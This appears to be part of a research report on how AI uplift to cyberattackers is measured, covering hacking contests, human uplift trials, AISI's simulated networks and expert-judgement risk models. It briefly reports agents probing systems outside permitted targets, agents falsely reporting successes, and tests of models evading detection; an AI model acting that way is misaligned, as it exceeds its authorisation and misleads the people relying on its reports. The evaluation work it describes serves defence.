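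The company reports the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges as a ratio, and the ratio shrinks as the weaker teams drop out of the comparison:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

AI was associated with more solved challenges among the weaker teams, but with faster work among the best ones. Among teams that solved a given challenge, AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5 per cent. According to Hack The Box's press release, the weaker AI teams were 12.5 per cent slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops.

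These results don't show that AI caused the difference, because the teams chose which group to enter. A team that enters with a working AI agent has already spent time building or configuring it, and is likely to be more motivated and skilled than a casual group of friends. Hack The Box calls the contest a "controlled comparison", but it didn't control the most important factor, which is how teams were assigned to groups. The company also sells training, and in its report it advises security chiefs to invest in training.

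The figures suggest that commitment may matter a lot. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27 per cent of the challenges and the human-only teams 16 per cent, a ratio of 1.7 rather than 3.2. (The press release attributes the 16 per cent to "top" human-only teams, which doesn't match the report's cover.) Some of the teams that solved nothing must have lacked the skills, and AI might have helped them, but others probably looked at one challenge and quit.

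The averaging method also inflates the headline number. Hack The Box calculates a ratio for each challenge and then averages them, so a hard challenge that few teams solved counts as much as an easy one. If 40 per cent of AI teams and 20 per cent of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, the ratio is 2. If three AI teams and five human-only teams solve a hard one, the ratio is about 5, because there were eight times as many human-only teams. The average is about 3.5, although AI teams solved only about twice as many challenges per team.

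Comparisons of the top teams are also less reliable because there were far fewer AI teams than human-only teams. If the company took the top 5 per cent of each group separately, its elite AI category contains only six teams, and the 4.1-fold speed advantage depends on those six. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. The report presents this gap as a sign of the limits of AI, and it may be one, especially as there were three challenges that no AI team solved. But the best of 958 human-only teams would usually beat the best of 120 AI teams even if the two groups were equally good.

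The speed figures also count only finishers. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that AI teams were "marginally slower on average" across all teams that solved something, while Hack The Box reports that they were 43 per cent faster. Both can be true if one figure is a mean and the other a median, because a few teams stuck in loops for a day would make the mean slower without changing the median much. The result would then depend on the choice of average, so it is a bad basis for planning.

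### A small trial with a large effect

In November 2026, a much smaller study, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found what RAND's trial had not. It put 40 people into 20 pairs, matched mainly on penetration-testing experience. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use a coding agent, and the other had to work without any language model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network, with no set path and no hidden token to find. Only the outer part of the network was reachable from outside, so participants had to break in and move further to reach the internal systems.

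| Result | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Average number of valid findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Found a weakness in an internal system | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Strayed outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent scored higher. If the agent made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, would occur about 4 times in 10,000. (There are 211 ways for one side to win at most two of 20 tosses. Doubling that to count both sides and dividing by the 1,048,576 possible outcomes gives 0.0004.) Forty people were enough to show this because the effect was so large and because matching similar people reduced the role of chance.

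The share of people who reached the internal systems matters more for judging real intrusions than the score, because an attacker can get in through one weakness and doesn't need to find 15. That share rose by 50 percentage points. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error is about 26 points, so the low end of the range is about 24 points, still above the 18 that RAND estimated for novices on its easiest chain.

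The two trials differed in several ways that could each account for some of the gap between their results. Yu and colleagues used a coding agent instead of a chatbot, and a newer model, which they picked partly because it seldom interrupted authorised tests with safety objections. They matched participants on penetration-testing experience, while many of RAND's participants were novices. They also gave credit for partial progress, whereas completing a whole chain is all or nothing. Comparing the two studies does not show how much each difference contributed.

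The people using the agent still guided it, intervening 1,131 times in all, about seven times an hour each, most often to tell it what to do next. When the researchers let the agent attack the network alone, it scored 76, better than the average person with or without it, but never got into an internal system. The researchers take this as a sign that people and agents together can get further than either can alone. That may be so, but they report only one solo run. Seven of the 20 people with the agent also failed to get inside, so a single failure would be unsurprising even if the agent were just as good by itself.

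The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI. The group with the agent made 505 attempts on targets outside the permitted area, compared with 8 in the other group, although four people accounted for most of them. This is a serious fault for a professional tester. A criminal has no permission to exceed, but an agent that probes unintended systems might still be a problem, since each extra probe gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

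### Why it is hard to measure how much AI helps people

All these studies share some difficulties, and a larger sample would not cure most of them.

Volunteers differ in how well they use AI. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, followed 41 players at a 24-hour university hacking contest and read the 2,299 messages in their conversations with an AI assistant. Vague requests and missing context often held the players back more than the model's reasoning did. Some players repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. Players who knew little about security but were experienced with AI got competitive scores, while those with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. The groups were small and the players rated their own skill, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

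If it holds, the usual division into novices and experts leaves out experience with AI tools. A trial might record a teenager who has used AI coding tools every day for two years as a novice, even though that teenager could be dangerous in practice. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected almost no uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but possibly real uplift for the same person six months later. Attackers outside a trial have that time to practice.

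Trials of AI in other fields have the same problem. One of the people who ran a biology study of 153 novices reports that 40 per cent of them never uploaded an image to the AI, although pictures might have helped it identify what was going wrong (METR, 2026). Training everyone beforehand would reduce this problem, but the trial would then measure what trained people can do rather than what people do now. Both are worth knowing, but one of Paskov's interviewees complained that studies often confuse them.

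Motivation is harder to fix, because participants have much less to gain than criminals do. Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan for completing the study, and Tang and colleagues paid 10 dollars. Someone attacking a tax office for money can keep trying for weeks, or move on to another target if the first is too difficult. An eight-hour trial with a fixed target allows neither, which probably makes success look harder than it is. But a practice target always has a way in and usually has nobody watching it, which makes success look easier.

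Participants also know whether they have the AI, because they would notice a dummy chatbot. People who expect AI to help may try harder with it, and people in the control group may become discouraged. The control group is also becoming less useful as a baseline. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 95 per cent had used language models for it in the past year. Taking the AI away from such people measures how well they cope without a familiar tool, and they may do worse than if they had never had it. Researchers can no longer measure the skills criminals had in 2022 for comparison.

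In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta had 62 employees attack for an hour with a search engine and then for an hour with the search engine and its Llama 3 model. Testing each person both with and without AI can get more from a small sample, but everybody got the AI second, after an hour of practice. Practice could therefore make the AI look more helpful than it was, and tiredness could make it look less helpful. Giving half of the employees the AI first would have reduced this problem, though they would have carried what they learned from it into the hour without it.

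Finally, AI models change faster than researchers can study them. Four leading models came out while the biology trial was running. According to METR, that trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker automated tests against them. A model may also change while keeping the same name. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a practitioner working on a cybersecurity study who noticed that the same model refused more requests after an update. The practitioner could no longer access the earlier version.

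RAND published its results in May 2026, about nine months after the newest chatbots it tested had come out. A month later, its own retest with a coding agent superseded those results. Of the 159 language-model users surveyed by Yu and colleagues, fewer than 9 per cent still relied mainly on a chatbot, and more than half mainly used general coding agents.

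## Can coding agents do the work that novices could not?

In spring 2026, RAND's researchers gave Claude Code the challenges from their trial, the harder of which nearly all of the 157 participants had failed to solve. The agent ran on two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen and colleagues reported in June that it solved each challenge in under an hour and that the models cost less than $20 for all the challenges together. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and had little to do except step in when a process froze.

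A coding agent can therefore do this particular work. It is less certain that a novice with a coding agent could do it, and much less certain that either could do it against a ministry's systems.

### What changed since the trial

The retest used newer models. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, while the most recent chatbots in the trial dated from August 2025. The retest also used an agent instead of a chatbot. Aguirre and colleagues had studied people who decided what to ask, judged the answers and chose when to give up, but in the retest the agent did nearly all of that. Running an August 2025 model as an agent would help show how much of the improvement came from using an agent.

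The retest does not measure human uplift, because no novices took part, with or without AI. The researchers operated the agent themselves. They knew that every challenge had a solution, so they had no reason to give up early.

A rough estimate is still possible using the trial's control group, in which almost nobody finished the harder chains. If every novice did as well with Claude Code as the researchers did, the uplift on those chains would be close to 100 percentage points. Suppose instead that 70 per cent of novices manage to install the agent, 80 per cent of those persist when something goes wrong, and the agent then succeeds 90 per cent of the time. About half of all novices would finish (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504). These percentages are invented, but about four in five novices would have to fail before the gain fell to the 18 points that novices gained from chatbots on the easiest chain.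 A proper trial with agents therefore seems very likely to find a large effect.

That effect might not carry over to real targets, partly because a real network usually has nothing like the hidden token, which proves to a novice that the agent has succeeded. Without that proof, a novice may not notice when an agent falsely reports success, as with the useless passwords in the GTG-1002 case.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by exploiting the progress a different model had already made on the same target. This slightly complicates the retest, since a run that starts from another model's work is not a fair measure of speed or cost. The finding matters more for public bodies that clean up badly after a break-in. If a council restores its website but leaves the first intruder's changes in place, the next attacker's agent may find them and have less to do.

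RAND's boldest conclusion is that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". This is a reasonable reading of the results for a single machine with a known flaw. Attacking a whole network is harder, and the same model, Opus 4.6, did much worse on one.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

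Opus 4.6 had solved all of RAND's challenges, but in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* it completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in an attack on a small, undefended network. Attacking a network is harder than those challenges partly because the steps depend on each other, so a model that cannot get past step 17 cannot try step 18.

The first model to finish was Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access. AISI has since reported these results for complete takeovers:

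| Reported in 2026 | Model | Range | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| July | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
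| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

With only ten runs, two equally good models could easily score 3 and 6 by luck. The December results are too lopsided for luck to explain.

AISI developed Zero Energy in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, which has weak defences and a path its designers planted for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) emphasises that Zero Energy has no planted path. The two models that solved it had no human help.

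Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, but these are the best figures from the 12 runs and shouldn't be taken as typical. A model that failed 22 per cent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so the result doesn't prove that the model never fails.

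Thesis9 also mentions an error in the setup that gave the model a head start. This is awkward because the lack of a planted route was supposed to be the main improvement over the older range. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed every time, in which case the error can't explain the difference between the models.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a subscriber could get them to do. Peter Haigh nevertheless argues in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC wants organisations to reassess their resilience now. That seems like good advice,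 since a public body takes longer to replace an old system than AI companies have recently taken to release a better model.

### Cheaper models and what a run costs

Most attackers cannot get a leading model with its safeguards off, but they can download an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested a Chinese model whose maker was about to release its weights. Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

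Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish the range, on 7 April. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released about three months later on 16 July, also finished it, though less reliably.

The joint evaluation also tested exploit development, using 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The test supplies the vulnerability and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The most capable models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Chrome is among the best-defended software in everyday use, so a model that fails there may still succeed against a council's unpatched booking system.

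Some of the models are very cheap to run. Each run on AISI's ranges has a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a run of that size cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest of the three on The Last Ones. But on shorter tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

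An attacker cares about the cost per successful takeover, which also depends on how often the model fails. At $85 a run, a model that succeeds three times in ten costs about $283 per takeover, and one that succeeds once in ten costs $850. The same $850 would buy about 700 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those runs would probably all stall at the same point against one well-maintained network, but among 700 different town halls, some might be so badly maintained that the early steps would be enough. This may help explain why the FBI found DeepSeek's cheaper models so common in attackers' copies of ARTEX.

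The budget also affects the success rate. Older models soon got stuck, so a larger budget rarely helped. Working with Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, AISI found that since November 2025 leading models can productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger. Later AISI work in several other fields also found that fixed-budget tests can underestimate a model. The percentages in the table therefore depend partly on how much AISI spent, and an intelligence service that badly wanted one ministry's files might spend much more.

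### Agents beside professional testers

AISI's figure of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. A few studies have instead tested agents and professionals on the same network, or tested agents on a network much like a real one.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested ten professionals, six existing AI agents and their own system, ARTEMIS, on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. ARTEMIS, in which several AI agents divide the work, is a research project and not the ARTEX of the official warnings. It came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 an hour for a professional.

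The agents did best at working systematically through everything on the network and at trying several attacks at once. Most of this work is reconnaissance, the tedious part of the job. The agents reported more false findings than the professionals and struggled with programs that have graphical interfaces.

An hourly rate is a poor measure of the whole saving because it excludes the time people spend setting up the system and checking its findings. False findings are also a bigger problem for a professional, whose client pays for an accurate report, than for a criminal, who can try each one at some risk of being noticed.

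Yu and colleagues' solo agent fits the same pattern, since it outscored the average person but never reached an internal system. Agents seem to have overtaken most people in breadth before depth, although the solo run was a single attempt and Lin's agents are now a year old. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 takeovers suggest that the newest models now have little trouble with depth, at least when nobody interferes.

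The American consultancy Booz Allen ran a larger comparison, without human competitors, for *The Offensive Frontier*. Its staff had 18 models attack a realistic company network and scored them from the network's own logs, a good method because models sometimes report successes that never happened. Claude Mythos scored 80, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Grok-4.5 came next with 49, then GPT-5.6 Sol with 46, and Kimi K3 scored 38.

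Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it was given one employee's stolen password. It was also the only model to pass the harder test, which required breaking in from outside without a password. The stolen-password test may be more realistic for governments, because the intruders in the North African case had stolen passwords, as did some of those behind the Chronus leak in Mexico.

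Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in Booz Allen's ranking, with a score of 13, but The Next Web reports that the ranking no longer held once Booz Allen added a cheap piece of software. Lin and colleagues similarly built a better agent, ARTEMIS, without training a new model. Defenders should therefore not be very reassured to learn that attackers are using a mediocre model.

### Tests without defenders

RAND's researchers concluded that capture-the-flag challenges "may be approaching saturation". A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, so it can no longer be used to compare them or measure further improvement. AISI has the same problem with its short tasks. No model could complete the expert-level ones before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them a year later. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version of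 Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Each of those tasks would take an expert at least eight hours.

Saturation doesn't mean that the models can break into any system, because someone built a way into every challenge and most ranges, so persistence always works there. A real intruder may spend a week looking for a route that doesn't exist. Zero Energy partly removes this advantage, which makes the models' success there impressive.

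AISI's older ranges also have no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has stronger controls, but no security team was watching it either. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones carried a 5 per cent chance that somebody would notice the attacker and shut them out, only 19 per cent of otherwise successful attacks would reach the end (0.95 to the power of 32). At 1 per cent a step, 72 per cent would. The success rates in the table are therefore close to what we should expect on a network that nobody is watching, and could be several times too high for one with an alert security team.

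Google and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security both found that real attacks with agents have been noisy. The ranges are weak evidence on whether agents could be quieter, because they don't penalise noise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more informative. In its tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51, although GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. On this evidence, the newer model is far better at breaking in but only about as good at hiding, which helps only those bodies that monitor their networks.

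Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into "fully hardened" targets. This seems to conflict with the model's record on Zero Energy, which AISI calls a hardened range. The most likely explanation is that the two evaluators mean different things by "hardened".

Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with live defenders would cost much more and depend on how skilled those defenders are. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with live monitoring and incident response. Defenders could also use AI, and a test that measures only the attacker does not account for this.

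### How much of a government network is in the tests?

The Last Ones is a fair model of a small public body, such as a town hall or a rural water district, with a few dozen machines, weak security and nobody on duty at night. The lack of defenders makes the test more realistic for such places. But the range is much smaller than a large agency's network. The intruder at the Mexican tax authority had access to 305 servers, about 15 times as many machines as in the whole range. Extra machines give an attacker more to search, but also more chances to find a forgotten one.

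The older ranges also begin after the attacker has access to the network, so they don't test whether a model can trick an employee into giving up a password or find a way in from outside, including through the neglected portals that the FBI says ARTEX is good at finding. A model's score on The Last Ones shows how far it might get once inside a council's network, but not how often it would get inside.

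It is harder to judge how well agents could attack old software. A 40-year-old benefits system may have flaws that nobody will ever fix, which helps the attacker. But it may also be so obscure that a model's training data contains almost nothing about it, or so dependent on menus that agents like Lin's would struggle. RAND's challenges and AISI's ranges don't show which effect is larger.

For public utilities, the relevant range is Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office section. A month later, the newer version completed the whole range three times in ten. The intruder at the Monterrey water utility, who used an older Claude model, got no further than a login page. Some of the difference must come from the model, but Cooling Tower is known to be possible to complete, and there may have been no way into the Monterrey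 server.

AISI has also tried models on a real public-sector system, its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how staff spent two weeks using the models to look for mistakes in the platform's cloud settings. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar study. Both were defensive exercises carried out with the owner's cooperation, which an outsider would not have had.

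## How are test results turned into estimates of attacker effort?

To turn a score such as "solved 12 of 50 challenges" into an estimate of attacker effort, analysts have to estimate how much effort each step takes attackers now, how much of that effort a model with that score would save, and how attackers would use what they saved. These estimates rest on much less data than the score does.

### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

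Google DeepMind published an early version of this approach in March 2025, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that the main risk from advanced AI in this field is a collapse in the cost of attack stages that used to be expensive. It proposed tracking the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

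The researchers chose seven types of attack for the basket, using Google's records of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers struggle most. For each stage, they considered the time, labour and knowledge it requires, and how hard it is to repeat against more targets. Finding a previously unknown flaw can take specialists months, so a model that did much of that research would save attackers far more effort than one that saved ten minutes on an email.

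The next stage was to build tests for the bottlenecks, and the last was to combine each model's results into a "cost differential score". DeepMind and outside partners wrote 50 new challenges, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12. It solved about 11 per cent of the reconnaissance challenges and 6 per cent of those on exploiting vulnerabilities, though these results are now only of historical interest.

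The published results report solve rates but leave out the last stage, with no cost differential score and no estimate of the hours or dollars a step takes with and without the model. Rodriguez and colleagues charted where AI might reduce costs, but they based the chart on what the model could solve. A solve rate shows that a model can sometimes do a task within 30 commands. The saving also depends on how much time or money a person would have needed for the task, which nobody measured.

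A later paper, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), reports how many dollars security agents spend as well as how often they succeed, and counts a run as failed if it exceeds its budget. The total covers the AI model and paid lookups in outside databases, but leaves out servers, storage and the time people spend reviewing the output. It is therefore a good measure of spending on the AI, but it doesn't show how much an attacker saves by using it.

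### Nine models of harm

The most detailed extension came in December 2025 from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, its researchers and their collaborators estimated the harm from nine kinds of attack, using this formula:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The formula doesn't include effort, so saving effort changes the result only if it leads more people to attack, lets each of them attack more often, or makes the attacks more successful or damaging.

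The nine scenarios range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments to a leading state that spies on a weapons manufacturer. None typically targets a government body, although the data theft scenario can include smaller agencies. The researchers divide each attack into ATT&CK tactics. Because the attack fails if any required step fails, they multiply the steps' chances of success to estimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If AI raised the chance of success at each of nine steps by a tenth, the whole attack would succeed about 2.4 times as often (1.1 to the power of 9).

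The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to connect the formula to AI. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Experts imagined that attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones, then estimated each part of the formula again. Nine human experts did this for one scenario, ransomware against small businesses, in two rounds with a discussion in between. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so the researchers used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

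In the ransomware scenario, a gang gets in through a flaw in a company's public website, copies the data, encrypts the originals and demands money. Both kinds of expert worked on this scenario, but the detailed figures come from the simulated ones:

| | Without AI | With the AI of late 2025: most likely value | With the AI of late 2025: 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
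| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% | 18% to 93% |
| Total annual harm | $102 million | $103 million | $9 million to $1.75 billion |

The two totals in the bottom row are not comparable, so their closeness does not show that AI made no difference. The $102 million without AI is the product of the most likely values, while the $103 million with AI is the peak of a very lopsided distribution from 100,000 simulations. Multiplying the most likely values for the AI case gives roughly $260 million, or 2.5 times the harm. SaferAI's researchers warn that multiplying such values is statistically unsound, so the 2.5 is only a rough correction.

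The range is more informative than either total. Its upper end is about 200 times its lower end. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts did, possibly more than ten times as large.

Another drawback of the model is that it gives both reconnaissance and exploit development a 100 per cent chance of success, because an attack without them would never start. Any help from AI at these stages has to appear elsewhere in the formula, for example as more attempts or a better chance of getting in. This sensibly avoids counting the same benefit twice, but it also means that nobody can calculate from the result how many days of reconnaissance the AI saved.

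### Bottlenecks, and several jobs at once

Some of the human experts thought that finding flaws and writing exploits took up most of a ransomware gang's time, and that AI could cut that time drastically. Others pointed to obstacles that AI leaves in place. The LockBit gang required a deposit of one bitcoin from anyone who wanted to join its programme, and an unknown gang may struggle to make its threats credible. A gang might also choose not to attack more often, for fear of drawing attention.

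The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the total time saved in a single intrusion. Suppose a job takes one person ten days, with three spent on reconnaissance, three on scripts and exploits, and four on the rest. If an assistant makes the first six days' work ten times faster, that work takes 0.6 days and the whole job takes 4.6, which is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the assistant did its part instantly, the job would still take four days.

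The answer changes when one person runs several jobs at once, because the limit is then how much of that person's own time each job uses. Suppose a coding agent needs 0.1 days of supervision during its 0.6 days of work. If the other four days of the job are all hands-on, the job uses 4.1 days of the person's time. If three of those four days are spent waiting, perhaps for an employee to open an email, it uses only 1.1 days.

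An attacker without AI can also start another job while waiting. In that case, the fair comparison is with seven days of work per job, not ten.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one job | 10 days | 4.6 days | 2.2 times |
| Person's time per job, if the last four days are all hands-on | 10 days | 4.1 days | 2.4 times |
| Person's time per job, if three of the last four days are waiting | 7 days | 1.1 days | 6.4 times |

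With the waiting included, in 77 days one person could do 11 jobs without AI and 70 jobs with it. All of these numbers are invented. The GTG-1002 campaign seems closest to the last row, since its operators spent minutes on stages that took Claude hours.

Failures reduce the gain from automation. If 30 per cent of the 11 manual jobs succeed but only 10 per cent of the 70 automated ones do, the attacker gets about three break-ins from the manual jobs and seven from the automated ones. That is about twice as many break-ins from more than six times as many jobs.

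*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that failures hardly constrain such attackers, because attacking on a massive scale can be worthwhile even when few attempts succeed. This works for a criminal who will take any victim, like the attacker who broke into Fortinet devices, but not for a spy who wants one particular ministry's files. For that ministry, the 2.2 figure is more relevant.

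### Expert judgement

Most of the numbers in SaferAI's models are opinions about how much AI would help. Nine of the 43 human experts invited agreed to take part, and some of their answers were odd. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had ignored that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Simulated experts are cheaper, but using them is circular because a language model is estimating how dangerous language models are. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem at length, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts. Several SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from the people who built the risk models.

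The simulated experts' answers may even be wrong in places about whether AI increases or reduces harm. In two of the nine scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated harm fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But SaferAI also found that their ranges were often narrower than those in the original estimates, which can lower an average by itself.

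For example, suppose the harm from an attack without AI is at least $1 million, most likely $2 million and at most $15 million. SaferAI's rule for averages adds the lowest value, four times the most likely value and the highest value, then divides by six, which gives $4 million. A simulated expert might raise the most likely value to $2.5 million but lower the maximum to $5 million. The average would then fall to about $2.7 million, even though the most likely harm has risen.

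I would not put much weight on the espionage result in particular.

 State-backed groups from China and Russia have kept using Claude, which would be strange if it slowed them down.

SaferAI's researchers reply that no data link benchmark scores directly to attackers' success, so the estimates require judgement. Trials with human participants are expensive, can't realistically include a top intelligence service, and can't test models that don't exist yet. The nuclear industry has long relied on structured expert judgement for similar reasons. The researchers also advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and hope that publishing them will let experts see where they disagree. These are good reasons for making the estimates. The researchers consider comparisons between scenarios more useful than the totals, but their reasons support those comparisons less strongly because eight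 of the nine scenarios depend on the same simulated experts.

### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because models still had room to improve on them. In late 2025, the best results it used were 55 per cent on a subset of Cybench and 12.5 per cent on BountyBench. Models that can take over AISI's hardest simulated network very probably have much less room to improve on these benchmarks.

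SaferAI made a second set of estimates for an AI that can solve even the hardest tasks SaferAI selected. In the ransomware scenario, using these estimates raises the peak of the distribution from $103 million to $196 million. But once a model reaches the top of the scale, further progress no longer changes the estimate.

Converting a score into a level of ability is also awkward. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. The researchers added these ranks to get 113. They then added the ranks from the easiest task upward (1 + 2 + 3 and so on) and stopped at the 14th task, because including the 15th would have taken the total past 113. They therefore treated a system that had solved five scattered tasks as able to solve the 14 easiest. They call the procedure imperfect.

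The score also depends on the software around the AI model, as it does in Booz Allen's ranking. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges this about its own hacking test.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) keeps the basic formula but uses a more realistic test, AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones, as evidence of what AI can do. The estimates still depend on judgement, because the researchers chose the attack volumes and success rates themselves and describe them as illustrative.

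### Checking the estimates against real attacks

Nobody can yet check a model of AI-assisted attacks against records of past attacks, the way insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that incident records seldom show what role AI played, attacks without AI are getting harder to find for comparison, and estimates of the damage vary widely between sources.

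SaferAI checked its ransomware figures for a world without AI against an outside estimate. Its figures put each ten-person gang's ransom income at about $2.1 million a year, or roughly $600 million when scaled up to all the gangs' affiliates. That is reasonably close to the outside estimate of $813 million for worldwide ransom payments in 2024. The estimates with AI have had no comparable check, and their range is so wide that almost any year's losses would fall within it.

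In the meantime, Jackson and colleagues suggest partial tests, such as changing one input at a time to see whether the conclusions hold. They also recommend comparing models with different structures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) offers one model for such a comparison, a network of probabilities that includes defensive measures. SaferAI's models leave out defenders' responses to AI because its researchers think attackers will probably adopt AI faster, though they say these responses could be added.

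Individual parts of the formula may be easier to check than the total. The simulated experts expected the AI of late 2025 to raise a ransomware gang's attempts from 200 to about 215 a year. In October 2026, the Chinese group Vapor Panda used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. Vapor Panda is not a ransomware gang, and SaferAI counts only attempts on businesses where the gang has already found a vulnerable website. Still, Vapor Panda attacked about a year's worth of targets in about a month, which suggests that the estimate was too low or that newer tools have made it out of date.

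## Does the effect appear in breach and cybercrime statistics?

If AI assistants have made reconnaissance and exploit development much easier, attackers should be breaking into more organisations, and more often through software flaws. Both have happened since 2025, but the trends began before coding agents worked well, and few statistics record whether an attacker used AI. The figures are consistent with a substantial effect from AI, but also with several more ordinary explanations.

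### More breaches through software flaws

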